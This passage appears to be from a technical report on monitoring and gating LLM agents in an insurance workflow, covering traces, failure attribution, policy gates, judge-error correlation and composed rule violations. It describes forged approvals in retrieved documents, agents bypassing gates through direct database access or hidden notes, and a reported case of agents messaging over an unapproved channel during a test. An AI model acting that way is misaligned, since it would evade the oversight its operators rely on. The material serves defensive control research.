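The 0% figure shows that a corrupted approval need not lead to a harmful action if the component that acts checks a source the attacker cannot alter. It does not measure how well a policy can recognise harmful actions. In the main trials, the oracle's policy was a copy of the answer key used for scoring, so the result had to be 0% if the code worked. The team then wrote a second policy without using the answer key, listing the allowed actions and the data each could touch. The result was again 0%, but the team had written both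 the tasks and the list, and its list matched the answer key on all 60 tasks. The Validator also has nothing to add when a policy is right about every task, but it would have something to add under the insurer's rule about adequate explanations.

The oracle checks only the proposed action, so it would also have missed the bakery's dropped zero. It protects only actions that pass through the Executor.

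The second attack was the forged approval in a retrieved document. No unsafe task went through with or without the defence, so the 0% here is not evidence for or against the Executor's checks. The forgery was so conspicuous that the Validator refused safe tasks too, 59% of them without the defence and 49% with it. Safin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance.

They then added an Observer, another call to the same model, which removed claims of prior approval from the summary before the Validator read it. Refusals of safe tasks fell from 49% to 7%. The Validator also began to approve about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the Executor blocked all of these. A subtler forgery would probably deceive both the Observer and the Validator more often.

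### What a trace leaves out

A trace should record what tools received and returned, because an agent's claim to have done something is not evidence that it did. If the data-gathering agent writes "sanctions screening complete", the insurer needs the search request and the sanctions service's response. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes an automatic check based on this principle, in which simple code used the tool results an agent had received to recalculate the total it reported. This caught 60% of failed runs, and 96% when the code also checked that every required tool call was made, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. A statistical monitor of the agents' behaviour caught 54% of the same failures and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs.

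Most of Dubey's agents ran on small models, and the tasks had totals that code could recalculate. Code could similarly check the record against the bakery's form, confirming that the insured value either appears in the form or is the sum of amounts that do. The $120,000 figure would fail this check. But the check would not catch a wrong, plausible figure that an agent had copied accurately from a register.

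The insurer can record what it sent to the scoring service and the 0.31 that came back, but it cannot see the data or reasoning behind the score. To extend the trace into the vendor's system, a contract can require the vendor to return a version number with each score and to keep its own trace under the same run identifier.

The contents that make a trace useful also make it sensitive. The bakery's file may include the owner's home address and past claims, and a full trace repeats them at nearly every step. The insurer can keep the contents in a separate store with tighter access and put only references in the trace. It can't delete everything early, because customers may dispute a decision months later and the law may require it to keep logs.

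Agents may also communicate outside the channels that tracing software records. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's agents, which were meant to work in isolation during a test, had exchanged messages through an unapproved channel. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends mapping which agents normally communicate and raising an alert when a new path appears. This would reveal a direct connection between the intake and binding agents if the network recorded it, but would miss notes that two agents left each other in the comment field of a customer's file, because both already have good reason to use the file.

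### Finding the step that went wrong

Even a complete trace takes time to read when a run has dozens of steps, so researchers have tested whether a language model can find the fault. The best-known test, Who&When, dates from 2025. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes it as containing 184 logs of failed runs, 126 from automatically generated teams of agents and 58 from a hand-built system called Magentic-One. Experts labelled each log with the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the original results, which Dubey cites, models identified the agent correctly in 53.5% of cases and the step in 14.2%.

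Newer results are better. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, October 2026) tests two methods using Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over fixed answers. In the simpler method, Jev reads the whole log and picks the decisive step. In the BLADE method, Jev first estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, then judges whether the decision used that information correctly, and finally uses those findings to pick a step. The table compares the two methods on Who&When and on three parts of its successor, Who&When Pro.

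| Failed runs | Step found, simplest method | Step found, BLADE | Agent found, BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built | 24.1% | 31.0% | 58.6% |
| Who&When, automatically generated | 50.0% | 54.0% | 66.7% |
| Pro, Magentic-One | 78.7% | 80.9% | 84.0% |
| Pro, DyLAN | 52.6% | 56.6% | 59.2% |
| Pro, MetaGPT | 54.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |

On the 58 hand-built logs, BLADE's advantage is four more correct answers, and a simple method that repeatedly halves the log did equally well. The gain in finding the step averaged 5.6 percentage points across all five sets (95% interval 2.8 to 8.6). Even the simplest method now scores well above 14.2%, so better models probably explain more of the progress since 2025 than better procedures do. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a language model asked directly found the step in 19.0% of the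 hand-built logs and 29.4% of the generated ones.

The high scores on Magentic-One should be interpreted cautiously. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro starts with successful runs, inserts one error into each, and keeps only the runs that then fail. This makes the cause of each failure certain, an advantage over labels that experts assign afterwards. But an inserted error may stand out from the surrounding text, and natural failures do not have a single planted fault. BLADE also did worse on longer runs in this set, finding the faulty step in 78.8% of runs with four to seven agent steps and 56.1% of those with more than seven.

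The logs do not record which information each step relied on, so BLADE has to infer it. An insurer that recorded this could supply it directly, though the benefit might be modest. Adding the inferred connections alone changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.5 points on the four sets where Guo and colleagues tested this. Judging how each step used its information added another 2.4 to 3.4 points. In one of their examples, a recorded calculation correctly named Honolulu and Braintree as the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy.

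*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that low scores come mostly from the tests, which accept only one cause per failure when several may be defensible. The bakery's case supports part of this argument. The decisive step is the intake agent's misreading, by the definition in Who&When. An engineer might equally blame the fact that no step compared the form with the record, and that may be the better thing to fix. Accepting several causes would raise the scores, but the insurer would still need a person to choose among the causes.

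All of these methods also start from a run already known to have failed. The run with the missing zero ended normally, with a policy issued and a payment taken, so nobody would have submitted it for diagnosis.

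## Checking each action before it takes effect

A trace lets an investigator work out afterwards why the insurer covered a $1.2 million bakery without an underwriter. To prevent this, a check has to run after the binding agent proposes the policy and before the policy-issuing tool acts. Such a check is a gate:

g(a, x, s) → {allow, refuse, escalate}

Here a is the proposed action, x is its arguments (the details the agent supplies with the call), and s is the current state of the insurer's records. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate in nearly the same way but with only two results, allow and reject. The insurer needs the third result because its rule on large risks requires a person to decide on the cover and does not forbid it.

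For the action "issue policy", the insured-value rule becomes three tests, which the gate applies in order:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The record has no insured value, or the value in the arguments differs from it | Refuse |
| The value is above $1 million, and the record has no underwriter's approval for at least that amount | Escalate |
| Neither of these is true | Allow |

A proposal for an $850,000 bakery passes the gate. A proposal for a $1.2 million bakery goes to an underwriter and passes once the underwriter has approved that amount. Agents must not be able to write the approval, just as they must not be able to write the screening result. The gate, like any check that reads only the record, does not detect the dropped zero.

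### Code, judges and combinations of the two

The insured-value gate is deterministic code that makes no model calls, so it takes almost no compute to run. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured less than a millisecond per step for checks of this kind in *Sapien*, a policy engine from Google.

Sapien is for general-purpose assistants, whose permitted actions change with every request. A language model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes rules for that task. For "pay my Acme invoice", the rules might allow a payment only to Acme, and only for an amount on an invoice the agent has already read. Code then enforces the rules. Writing them took 43 to 100 seconds per task on AgentDojo, a set of short tasks. The insurer can avoid that delay by writing its rules once, because its workflow always does the same job.

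To test the rules, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would reach the attacker's goal. Sapien's rules excluded 93% to 95% of the attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a set of longer office tasks, they excluded 65% of 212 attacks, compared with 32% for a simple list of permitted tools. More than four-fifths of the remaining attacks can't be reliably detected by code because they depended on meaning, such as a false statement in a message that the agent was allowed to send.

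The alternative is a judge, a language model that reads the proposed action and decides whether it complies. Checking the insurer's rule on adequate explanations requires a judge, unless a person reads every letter. Sapien also uses a judge for narrow questions, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. These checks added 1.4 to 3.5 seconds per AgentDojo task, with an average of 0.6 checks per task. A judge may also give different answers on the same case.

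*Think Before You Act* (2026) reports costs for JevAct, a gate that combines code with a judge. The judge is usually Kev, an open-source model similar to Jev, which was used in the BLADE tests. On simulated airline tasks, Kev cost at most $0.0017 per task, while GPT-4.1 as the judge cost about $0.02. At those rates, judging the insurer's 5,000 daily applications would cost about $8.50 a day with Kev or $115 with GPT-4.1, although longer files would cost more.

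JevAct counts a judge's answer as a violation only if Kev gives the compliant answer a probability of 5% or less. This limits false alarms but lets doubtful cases through. In a single run over 50 airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rate rose from 50% without a gate to 72% with the full gate. It was 68% with code checks alone and 57% with the judge's questions alone. The four-point difference between the full gate and code checks alone is only two tasks, so it is unclear whether the judge added anything to the code.

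Judges tend to miss problems that appear only when someone compares several messages. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the judge attached to their company's food-ordering agent. In one batch of test conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring problems and the automated gate caught two. In another, it caught none of 23 confirmed defects.

Much of this failure came from how the company had connected the system. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected faults, but the gate blocked nothing because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests. The judge's scoring form also had no category for errors in the order or its confirmation, so 113 of 114 notes about such errors ended up under "brand voice". Some of the notes may have been false alarms. Even so, a company that sees sensible comments from its judge could wrongly assume that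 its gate works.

In a hybrid gate, a model extracts facts and fixed rules make the decision. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes one built to protect agents against instructions hidden in the documents they read. Code fills in the facts it can determine directly, such as which tool the agent wants to call. For the rest, such as whether an account number came from the user or from an untrusted email, a model picks from a fixed list of values. Fixed rules then allow or deny the call. Before deployment, a program called a solver checks whether any combination of these values would violate a stated security requirement.

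The insurer could use a hybrid gate if underwriters sent their approvals by email. A model would judge whether the email approved this risk, answering "yes", "no" or "unclear", and code would escalate any answer except "yes". A hidden instruction in the email could still make the model wrongly answer "yes", but it could not change the rule or approve a different action.

On AgentDyn, a set of tasks whose course depends on what the agent finds, ActGov cut the success rate of attacks on an agent running DeepSeek-v4-pro from 8.6% to 0.7%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 77% to 60%. With rules developed on AgentDojo instead, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of ordinary tasks. An insurer that added a new line of business could see a similar drop in completed tasks if its rules did not cover it.

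| | Code | Judge | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing per check | Roughly $0.0003 to $0.02 per airline task | At least one model call when a fact needs interpretation |
| Delay | Under 1 ms | Typically seconds for a language model | Similar to a judge's when it calls a model |
| Repeatability | Same inputs, same result | May vary | Rules repeat exactly, extracted facts may vary |
| Typical error | A badly written rule or wrong data | Missing a violation that spans several messages | A wrong fact, or rules too strict for a new task |

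The rules on insured value, screening and exposure therefore belong in code. A judge is worth its extra cost and uncertainty for questions that code cannot answer.

### After a refusal

After a refusal, the agent can revise its proposal, a person can take over, or the run can end. Sapien returns the refusal to the agent with the condition that failed. On Toolathlon, an agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash resolved 84% of its blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, an allowed call followed only 17 of 54 refusals, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Tiffany and colleagues explain that refusals on these short tasks mostly blocked the action the user had asked for, so the agent had no alternative. Each refusal also required another model call, which took 4 to 11 seconds on average.

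Letting the agent revise its proposal works for the sanctions rule when the agent has only skipped the search. The gate blocks the proposal, the agent runs the search, and the next proposal passes. Revision doesn't work for a bakery that needs $1.2 million of cover, because no change the agent makes can replace the underwriter's approval. Detailed feedback could do harm here, since an agent that learns the limit is $1 million might split the cover into two policies. If the search finds the applicant on a sanctions list, the run should end without another attempt.

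Agents can also get stuck. On one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. JevAct prevents endless loops by allowing two revisions of a proposed change and then carrying out the next proposal without a check, so an agent that keeps proposing a forbidden action can succeed on its third attempt. For the insurer, the file should instead go to a person when the attempts run out.

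### What gates added in an airline experiment

Reddy and colleagues measured how much gates help on the airline part of τ²-bench, a test set in which an agent serves a simulated customer. The booking tools accept any well-formed request, even if the airline's written policy forbids it. An agent can therefore cancel a non-refundable ticket and receive a normal confirmation. The test scores the final state of the database, so it can detect such mistakes.

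The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini and attempted each of 50 tasks five times. It succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6%). In 78% of the observed failures, the database ended up wrong even though no tool had reported an error. Retrying doesn't solve this in live use, because the operator doesn't know which runs need a second attempt.

Reddy and colleagues then added four gates, written in code, that blocked ineligible cancellations, incorrect baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent had not read. Success rose to 105 of 250 runs (42.0%), a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.0 to 21.2). In a replication with new random seeds and 750 runs per condition, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

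The replication makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it used the same 50 tasks, so it doesn't show how the gates would perform on new ones. Most of the gain came on the 26 tasks where a gate blocked an action, as expected if the gates caused it. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding on all five attempts for 26% of tasks, up from 8%.

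In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across several combinations of model and settings, agents with the gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, and agents without them succeeded in at most one. The false information did not affect the gate because it checked the booking record instead of the conversation.

Reddy and colleagues also audited five candidate gates, the four above and one for basic-economy tickets. A gate's precision is the share of its refusals that were correct. They counted a refusal as correct if the reference solution also avoided the refused action. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the success rate when they removed that gate from the five.

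| Gate | Refusals | Precision | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before writing | 90 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 100% | +4 |

The baggage gate was right twice and wrong 40 times. It gave the same answer every time, but the rule in its code was wrong. An insurer's gate with the same precision that refused 100 applications a day would hold up about 95 good ones. Precision also doesn't measure the violations a gate lets through. The 161 correct refusals came from repeated attempts at the same few dozen tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 161 separate cases.

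Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced nearly all of the gain. The last column supports this only weakly. If the gate accounted for about 12 points, removing it should reduce the gain by far more than 2.

Two further tests examined where gates don't help. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools already reject forbidden requests, so a gate only repeats their checks. Successful runs went from 40 of 64 without gates to 37 with them. The difference could be chance, though a bug in the gates had also blocked some corrected retries. On 200 entries from BFCL, a function-calling test where bad calls generally return errors, the gate blocked no calls and success barely changed (52.5% without it, 51.0% with it). These results fit the explanation that gates help when a tool would otherwise carry out a forbidden action.

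With gpt-5.2, a stronger model, the same four gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, and nobody has replicated the result. In 43 of the 250 runs, the model still attempted at least one change that the gates blocked.

Both models are now old, and newer ones may break fewer rules or respond differently to a refusal. *Think Before You Act* includes somewhat newer agents on the same airline tasks, but uses JevAct instead of Reddy and colleagues' gates. The share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs rose from 72% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and fell from 68% to 66% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, changes of two tasks and one task out of 50. JevAct sent back only 0.08 proposals per run for Opus 4.6, so it had little opportunity to improve the results.

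A gate is still necessary when it produces a smaller gain in success. An agent that broke the $1 million rule in one case out of 5,000 would look almost perfect on a set of 50 tasks, but the insurer would have a violation every day. A correct gate with accurate data would stop that case.

Some of the benefit may also come from giving the model a second chance. When JevAct sent back every proposed change once without checking it, GPT-4.1 did no better than with no gate. But for gpt-oss-120b, an open model, sending changes back unchecked raised three-run success from 32% to 42%, as much as the real gate did.

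Even a perfect policy gate would miss errors that do not violate policy. JevAct's developers examined 101 incorrect calls and found that 42 failed none of the compiled policy questions. Those calls were wrong because they did not match what the customer had asked for, as would happen if an agent issued an insurance policy for the wrong shop at the right price.

### When the gate itself fails

When a gate crashes or the database it reads is unavailable, the gate either allows the action (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed). Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open and record the error, so that a fault does not block legitimate work.

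Failing closed is most clearly justified for sanctions screening, because applicants can usually wait out a one-hour outage, whereas binding cover for a listed firm would be illegal. The same reasoning applies to the $1 million rule, because the insurer can't simply withdraw a policy once it has taken effect. If applications arrive evenly around the clock, about 208 come in during a one-hour outage. If 2% of them exceed the threshold, failing open would let about four through without that check.

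Failing closed can also do harm. A bakery whose old policy expires at midnight could be left uninsured because of a fault at the insurer, and a fire that night could ruin it. The case for failing open is even stronger when the check covers only the style of a letter, because a mistake does little harm and the insurer can send a correction. But an attacker who can crash a gate gains much more if it fails open.

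Sending all 208 affected cases to the insurer's reviewers would take them more than four days at 50 a day. It makes more sense to hold most cases in a queue, run them through the gate when it recovers, and give reviewers only those that can't wait. The insurer should decide how to handle a gate failure separately for each rule, and test each decision by switching the gate off on purpose.

### Actions that never reach the gate

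A gate checks only the actions that pass through it. Suppose the insurer's gate examines every call to the policy-issuing tool, but the binding agent can also run code and has the password to the policy database. The agent could create a policy directly in the database, and the gate would have no record of it.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. They include calling a tool over a network, starting another program, opening a direct connection, delegating to another agent, and leaving a job for a scheduler to run later. Toyoda and colleagues compiled the list in discussion with two AI models, and it may not be complete. They then worked out which paths a control would check in eight arrangements, one of which has no control.

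A gateway that handles only calls to remote tools covers one of the 15 paths, or three if local tools also go through it. Controls inside the program that runs the agent cover five. A control in the operating system's kernel, the core software through which programs reach files and networks, could cover 13. But it would detect only low-level events, such as a program opening a file. It would have no information that the file belonged to a $1.2 million application, so it couldn't apply the underwriting rule.

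guardscope is also a tool for measuring this coverage. It makes an agent program carry out 15 scripted actions and compares the control's log with an independent record from the kernel. These actions use only four of the 15 paths, so most of the coverage table remains untested. When Toyoda and colleagues combined a gateway with checks inside the agent program, the controls examined all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included writing files and opening network connections, took effect without any policy check.

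ActPlane, the one kernel-level product they tested, checked seven of those eight other actions and none of the tool calls, well short of what a control in that position could cover in theory. Together, the two arrangements would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. The researchers chose the actions to exercise different routes, so these numbers don't measure how often real agents bypass a gate.

The surest way to check requests to bind cover is to put the check inside the system that issues policies, so that every request passes through it. Reddy and colleagues recommend building policy into the tool where possible, and Safin and colleagues' Executor, described earlier, worked on a similar principle. A check inside the insurer's system does not help with actions that no insurer system receives, such as an agent sending the bakery's file to an outside address. To stop those, the insurer has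 to block network connections that the agent doesn't need.

### Whether a judge shares the agent's errors

A common objection to judges is that a judge built on the same model family as the agent will make the same mistakes. If both take "insured value" to mean the building without its contents, the judge will approve the cases the agent gets wrong. Buying the judge from another company seems an obvious solution.

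*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gave that solution some support. It found that models' errors were more alike when the models came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, which suggests that the benefit of changing developer could shrink as models improve.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this with newer models. The models acted as judges and picked the better of two answers. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the judges' errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two judges err on exactly the same cases. On one test set, the average correlation was 0.42 for leading models from different providers and 0.40 for three Gemini models from Google, so changing provider made no clear difference. Adjusting for how hard the questions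 were for weaker models barely changed the correlation among the leading models.

A short calculation shows why this matters for a gate. Suppose that an agent and a judge each get a yes-or-no question wrong with probability p, and that their errors have correlation ρ. When the agent is wrong, the probability that the judge is wrong too is:

p + ρ(1 − p)

If p is 10%, close to the leading judges' average error rate on that test set, an independent judge would miss 10% of the agent's errors, and a judge with ρ at 0.42 would miss about 48%. The second judge would still be right 90% of the time, so measuring its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

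Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group of n is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation within the group. Three judges built on GPT, Claude and Grok models had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open models had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5.

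Combining strong and weak models gave more independent evidence, because the correlation between the two groups was only 0.07. But the smaller models were wrong about a third of the time. At these rates, a smaller model checking an agent that is wrong 10% of the time would still miss about 44% of the agent's errors and object to about a third of its correct actions. A vote among all 11 models was right in 91.5% of cases, while a vote among only the three from GPT, Claude and Grok was right in 93.3%.

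Some shared "errors" may be faults in the answer key. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges and models like Kev made errors on the same cases, even across vendors. Its data could not distinguish between possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters. If the raters' standards were unclear, two judges could both disagree with the key without sharing a flaw.

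Another reply is that judging an action is easier than choosing it. The agent has to manage a whole conversation, whereas the judge may only have to decide whether the customer confirmed the price. *Think Before You Act* offers a limited test of this. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, average success was 53% without a gate, 67% when GPT-4.1 was also the judge, and 72% when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge. With Haiku as the agent, average success was 55% without a gate, 65% with Haiku as its own judge, and 66% with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Using the same model for both roles therefore lowered success only slightly, if at all, compared with using a different judge. But all of these gates also included code checks, which had produced most of the improvement in the separate test, so the result doesn't show that a model can reliably detect its own errors.

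*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues for using fixed checks rather than relying only on LLM judges. All the agents and judges it tested came from one model family, so its results don't show whether the faults it found also occur in others. The case for checks written in code doesn't depend on those results, because code that compares an amount with $1 million doesn't share the agent's training. However, if a model wrote the rule, it could have put its own misreading of the policy into the code.

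None of these studies directly measured how often a judge misses an agent's own policy violations in a workflow like the insurer's, and choosing between two answers is a different task. The insurer can measure this by collecting cases the agent got wrong and counting how many the judge approves. The daily review of 50 cases would supply too few violations. Planting errors would be faster, but they would reflect what testers expect to go wrong and might miss the blind spots the two models share. The insurer would also have to repeat the measurement after each update to the agent because, as *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) explains, an unchanged judge's error rate can differ from one version of the agent to the next.

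## Violations that no single step reveals

A bakery owner who wants $1.2 million of cover could send the insurer two applications for $600,000 each, one for the building and one for the contents. Both pass the gate on insured value, and every agent does its job correctly in both runs. If the insurer's rule applies to the total insured value for the same premises, the two runs together break it. This is a composed violation, in which a whole run or group of runs breaches policy although every step passes its own check.

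The missing zero was a different problem because the intake agent itself made a mistake, which a better check comparing its record with the form would have found. The argument for treating composed violations separately is that better checks on individual steps would not find them.

### What a step check cannot decide

The argument starts from a premise that is hard to dispute, that some policies apply to a whole run or several runs. The $1 million rule applies to the cover the insurer finally provides, whatever number was in the file at intake. The sanctions rule concerns the order of events, and the postcode cap limits a day's total. Such rules may be a minority of those in a manual.

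A check that sees only one step cannot evaluate such a policy. Suppose two runs end with the same request, to issue an $850,000 insurance policy to the same applicant, but only one run included a sanctions search before the request. A check that receives only the request gets identical input both times, so it has no basis for allowing one and refusing the other, whether the check is code, a language model or a person. Making the check more accurate doesn't help, because the information it lacks is not in its input.

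The weak point in the argument is the phrase "sees only one step". The gates in the previous section run at a single step, but they also read the insurer's records. A gate that can read the dated search result can apply the sanctions rule, and one that can read the day's total can apply the cap. Such a gate is a run-level check that runs at one step. Gates at individual steps can therefore work, but they need access to everything the policy depends on, and somebody has to store that information and keep it accurate.

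Stricter rules for each step can also guarantee that a wider rule is kept. If the insurer ran five copies of the binding agent and let each add at most $4 million per postcode per day, the daily total for a postcode could never exceed $20 million, and no copy would need access to the others' records. But a copy that had used up its share would refuse a bakery even if the postcode's total was still below $20 million.

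### Four ways for correct steps to break a rule

Composed violations take at least four forms, which need different repairs.

In authority creep, components that each stay within a narrow permission together make a decision that policy reserves for someone else. Suppose that, under the manual, any applicant with three or more material claims must go to an underwriter, and only an underwriter may decide that a claim is immaterial. The data-gathering agent, which has permission to tidy the claims history, finds three claims and removes the smallest, $900 for a broken window, as clutter. The gate then counts two claims and lets the case through without an underwriter. The agent was allowed to edit the list and the gate counted correctly, but removing the window claim amounted to deciding that it was immaterial. To detect this, a check must trace the count back through every edit and establish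 whether each editor had the authority to change it.

In threshold laundering, which can happen without anyone intending it, a gate applies the right test too early. Suppose the insurer checked the insured value right after intake, when the bakery's record showed $950,000. The data-gathering agent then finds a storeroom on the lease that the form left out, and correctly adds $150,000. The insurer issues a policy for $1.1 million that no underwriter has seen. Repeating the test on the final value fixes this, which is why the gate in the previous section runs at binding. The gap would reopen if the owner could later raise the cover through an amendment tool that lacked the same gate.

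A cumulative sum violation occurs when each item is within its own limit but the total exceeds a limit that nothing checks. The two $600,000 applications are an example. Moving an existing gate doesn't help, because no gate tracks the total. The insurer has to build one that does. US law makes it an offence to deliberately split cash transactions to avoid a bank's reporting threshold, but agents can exceed a total without anyone intending it. *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, describes a company that limits itself to one contact per customer per day. Its five agents, one for each of five product lines, each keep to that limit, but together they send the customer five messages.

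A violation can arise from a combination of different kinds of quantities. An insurance applicant's claims history, building age and insured value might each be acceptable, but their combined risk score would have required an underwriter, and nobody calculates that score.

In context collapse, a person makes the decision using a file that has lost facts that would have changed their mind. Suppose a bakery's $1.2 million insurance application correctly goes to an underwriter. The broker's letter discloses that a $90,000 fire claim is still under investigation, that the bakery recently went two months without insurance, and that a neighbour is suing it. The data-gathering agent's summary omits the two uninsured months. The pricing agent keeps the $90,000 figure but omits that the claim is under investigation, and the page prepared for the underwriter omits the lawsuit because it did not affect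 the price. Each summary accurately reflects the text it was made from, but the underwriter approves an application they would have declined after reading the full letter.

A more careful underwriter could not have done better with that page. Longer summaries would lose less information at each stage, but they could still leave out the fact that mattered.

Context collapse violates the insurer's manual only if the manual requires the underwriter to review what the applicant submitted. If it requires only an underwriter's approval, the workflow complied. A better step check, with access to both the letter and the summary, could also help by listing the facts missing from the summary, although it would be harder to tell which of them would change the decision.

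### Recomputing from the original inputs

All four types have a common remedy, which is to base the last check before the action on the original inputs instead of on values that agents have passed along. In the case of the removed window claim, it would work like this:

1. The insurer stores the form, the broker's letter and the claims register's reply unaltered, where no agent can change them. When an agent removes an item from its working copy, the software marks the item as removed and keeps it.
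2. When the binding agent proposes to issue the policy, separate code recomputes the quantity that the rule limits, using the manual's definition. It counts three claims, because no underwriter has ruled any of them immaterial.
3. The code compares this count with the rule and sends the case to an underwriter.
4. It also compares the count with the two claims that the workflow passed on. The difference shows that some step changed the number, and the trace shows which one.

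The table applies the same method to each of the examples.

| Type | What the check recomputes | What the workflow used | Result from the original inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority creep | Claims that no underwriter has ruled immaterial | 2 | 3 |
| Threshold laundering | Insured value at binding | $950,000 | $1.1 million |
| Cumulative sum violation | Total cover for the premises | $600,000 | $1.2 million |
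| Context collapse | The underwriter's decision | Approve | Decline |

Recomputation would also catch the missing zero, unless the second reading of the form repeated the mistake. But if the second reading wrongly disagreed with the first in 1% of cases, it would produce 50 false mismatches a day, enough to occupy the insurer's reviewers completely. The insurer could avoid reviewing most of these by escalating a mismatch only when the two values fall on opposite sides of the limit.

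If the data-gathering agent had deleted the window claim from the only copy, no later check could detect that it had existed. The recomputation can also be wrong because the documents are misleading, for example when one fire appears under two claim numbers and the code counts it twice. And if the rule depends on a word like "material", someone has to interpret it. A language model that recomputes the answer may misread the rule in the same way as the workflow and agree with its answer, for the reasons given in the previous section.

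Context collapse takes the most work to check, because recomputing the underwriter's decision means making it again from the full submission. If 100 of the insurer's 5,000 daily cases exceed $1 million and each takes ten minutes to recheck, the checks would take about 17 hours of work a day. Giving the underwriter the original letter along with the summary from the start would take less work.

### Enforcing the order of steps during a run

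Rules about order are the easiest composed violations to prevent, because software can check them against the trace before each tool call. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system called Agent-C that does this. In a notation close to theirs, the insurer's sanctions rule would be:

Before(issue_policy(applicant = a), True, search_sanctions(name = b), b == a && output == "no match")

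Whenever the agent calls the policy-issuing tool for applicant a, an earlier sanctions search for a must have returned "no match". "True" means the rule applies to every such call. The developer could replace it with a condition, such as a minimum insured value.

An After rule describes something that must follow. For example, the insurer might require the workflow to send the documents once it has issued a policy:

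After(issue_policy(applicant = a), True, send_documents(recipient = b), b == a)

The two kinds of rule fail at different times. Issuing a policy without a search would break the Before rule immediately, and no later action could repair that. The After rule can't fail while the run continues, because the agent might still send the documents. Agent-C therefore checks whether any continuation of the run could satisfy all the rules. It translates the rules and the trace, including the proposed call, into a logical formula and passes the formula to a solver. If the formula has no solution, Agent-C rejects the call. If the agent tries to finish without sending the documents, Agent-C records that the run ended in error, but it does not send them or cancel the policy.

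After Agent-C rejects a call, the model has to propose another. With an open model, Agent-C can discard the text of the rejected call and resume from just before it. Most commercial models don't expose the probabilities that this requires, so Agent-C sends the whole prompt again, and each retry uses additional tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for). After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C stops retrying and gives the model an error message.

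Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the forerunner of the τ²-bench tasks in the previous section. Conformance with the policies rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, both models from 2025. Agent-C's design guarantees the 100% figures, since it never lets through a call that breaks its rules. They are not evidence that the rules correctly captured the shop's or the airline's written policy.

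A more informative measure is the share of tasks that agents completed while complying, which rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The gain was much larger for Qwen3-32B, an open model, which went from 25.5% to 53.3% on the retail tasks. With DynaGuard, a language-model judge, instead of Agent-C, the same model completed only 9.6%.

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 34 tasks in which a customer tries to obtain something forbidden. In a similar case from τ-bench, a customer who had paid by credit card demands a refund to a PayPal account. Without a guard, Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions prohibited it. Agent-C looked up the original payment method in the shop's records and blocked the refund.

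Developers who combine rules have to check that none of them blocks legitimate work. Suppose the insurer requires a sanctions search before binding and a completed application form before any sanctions search. Each rule makes sense for a new applicant, but the second stops the insurer from rescreening existing customers when the sanctions lists change.

Agent-C assumes that nothing else changes the tools' data while it checks a call. This assumption is reasonable for one customer's order, but not for a postcode total that other runs are adding to at the same time.

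### Counters that several runs share

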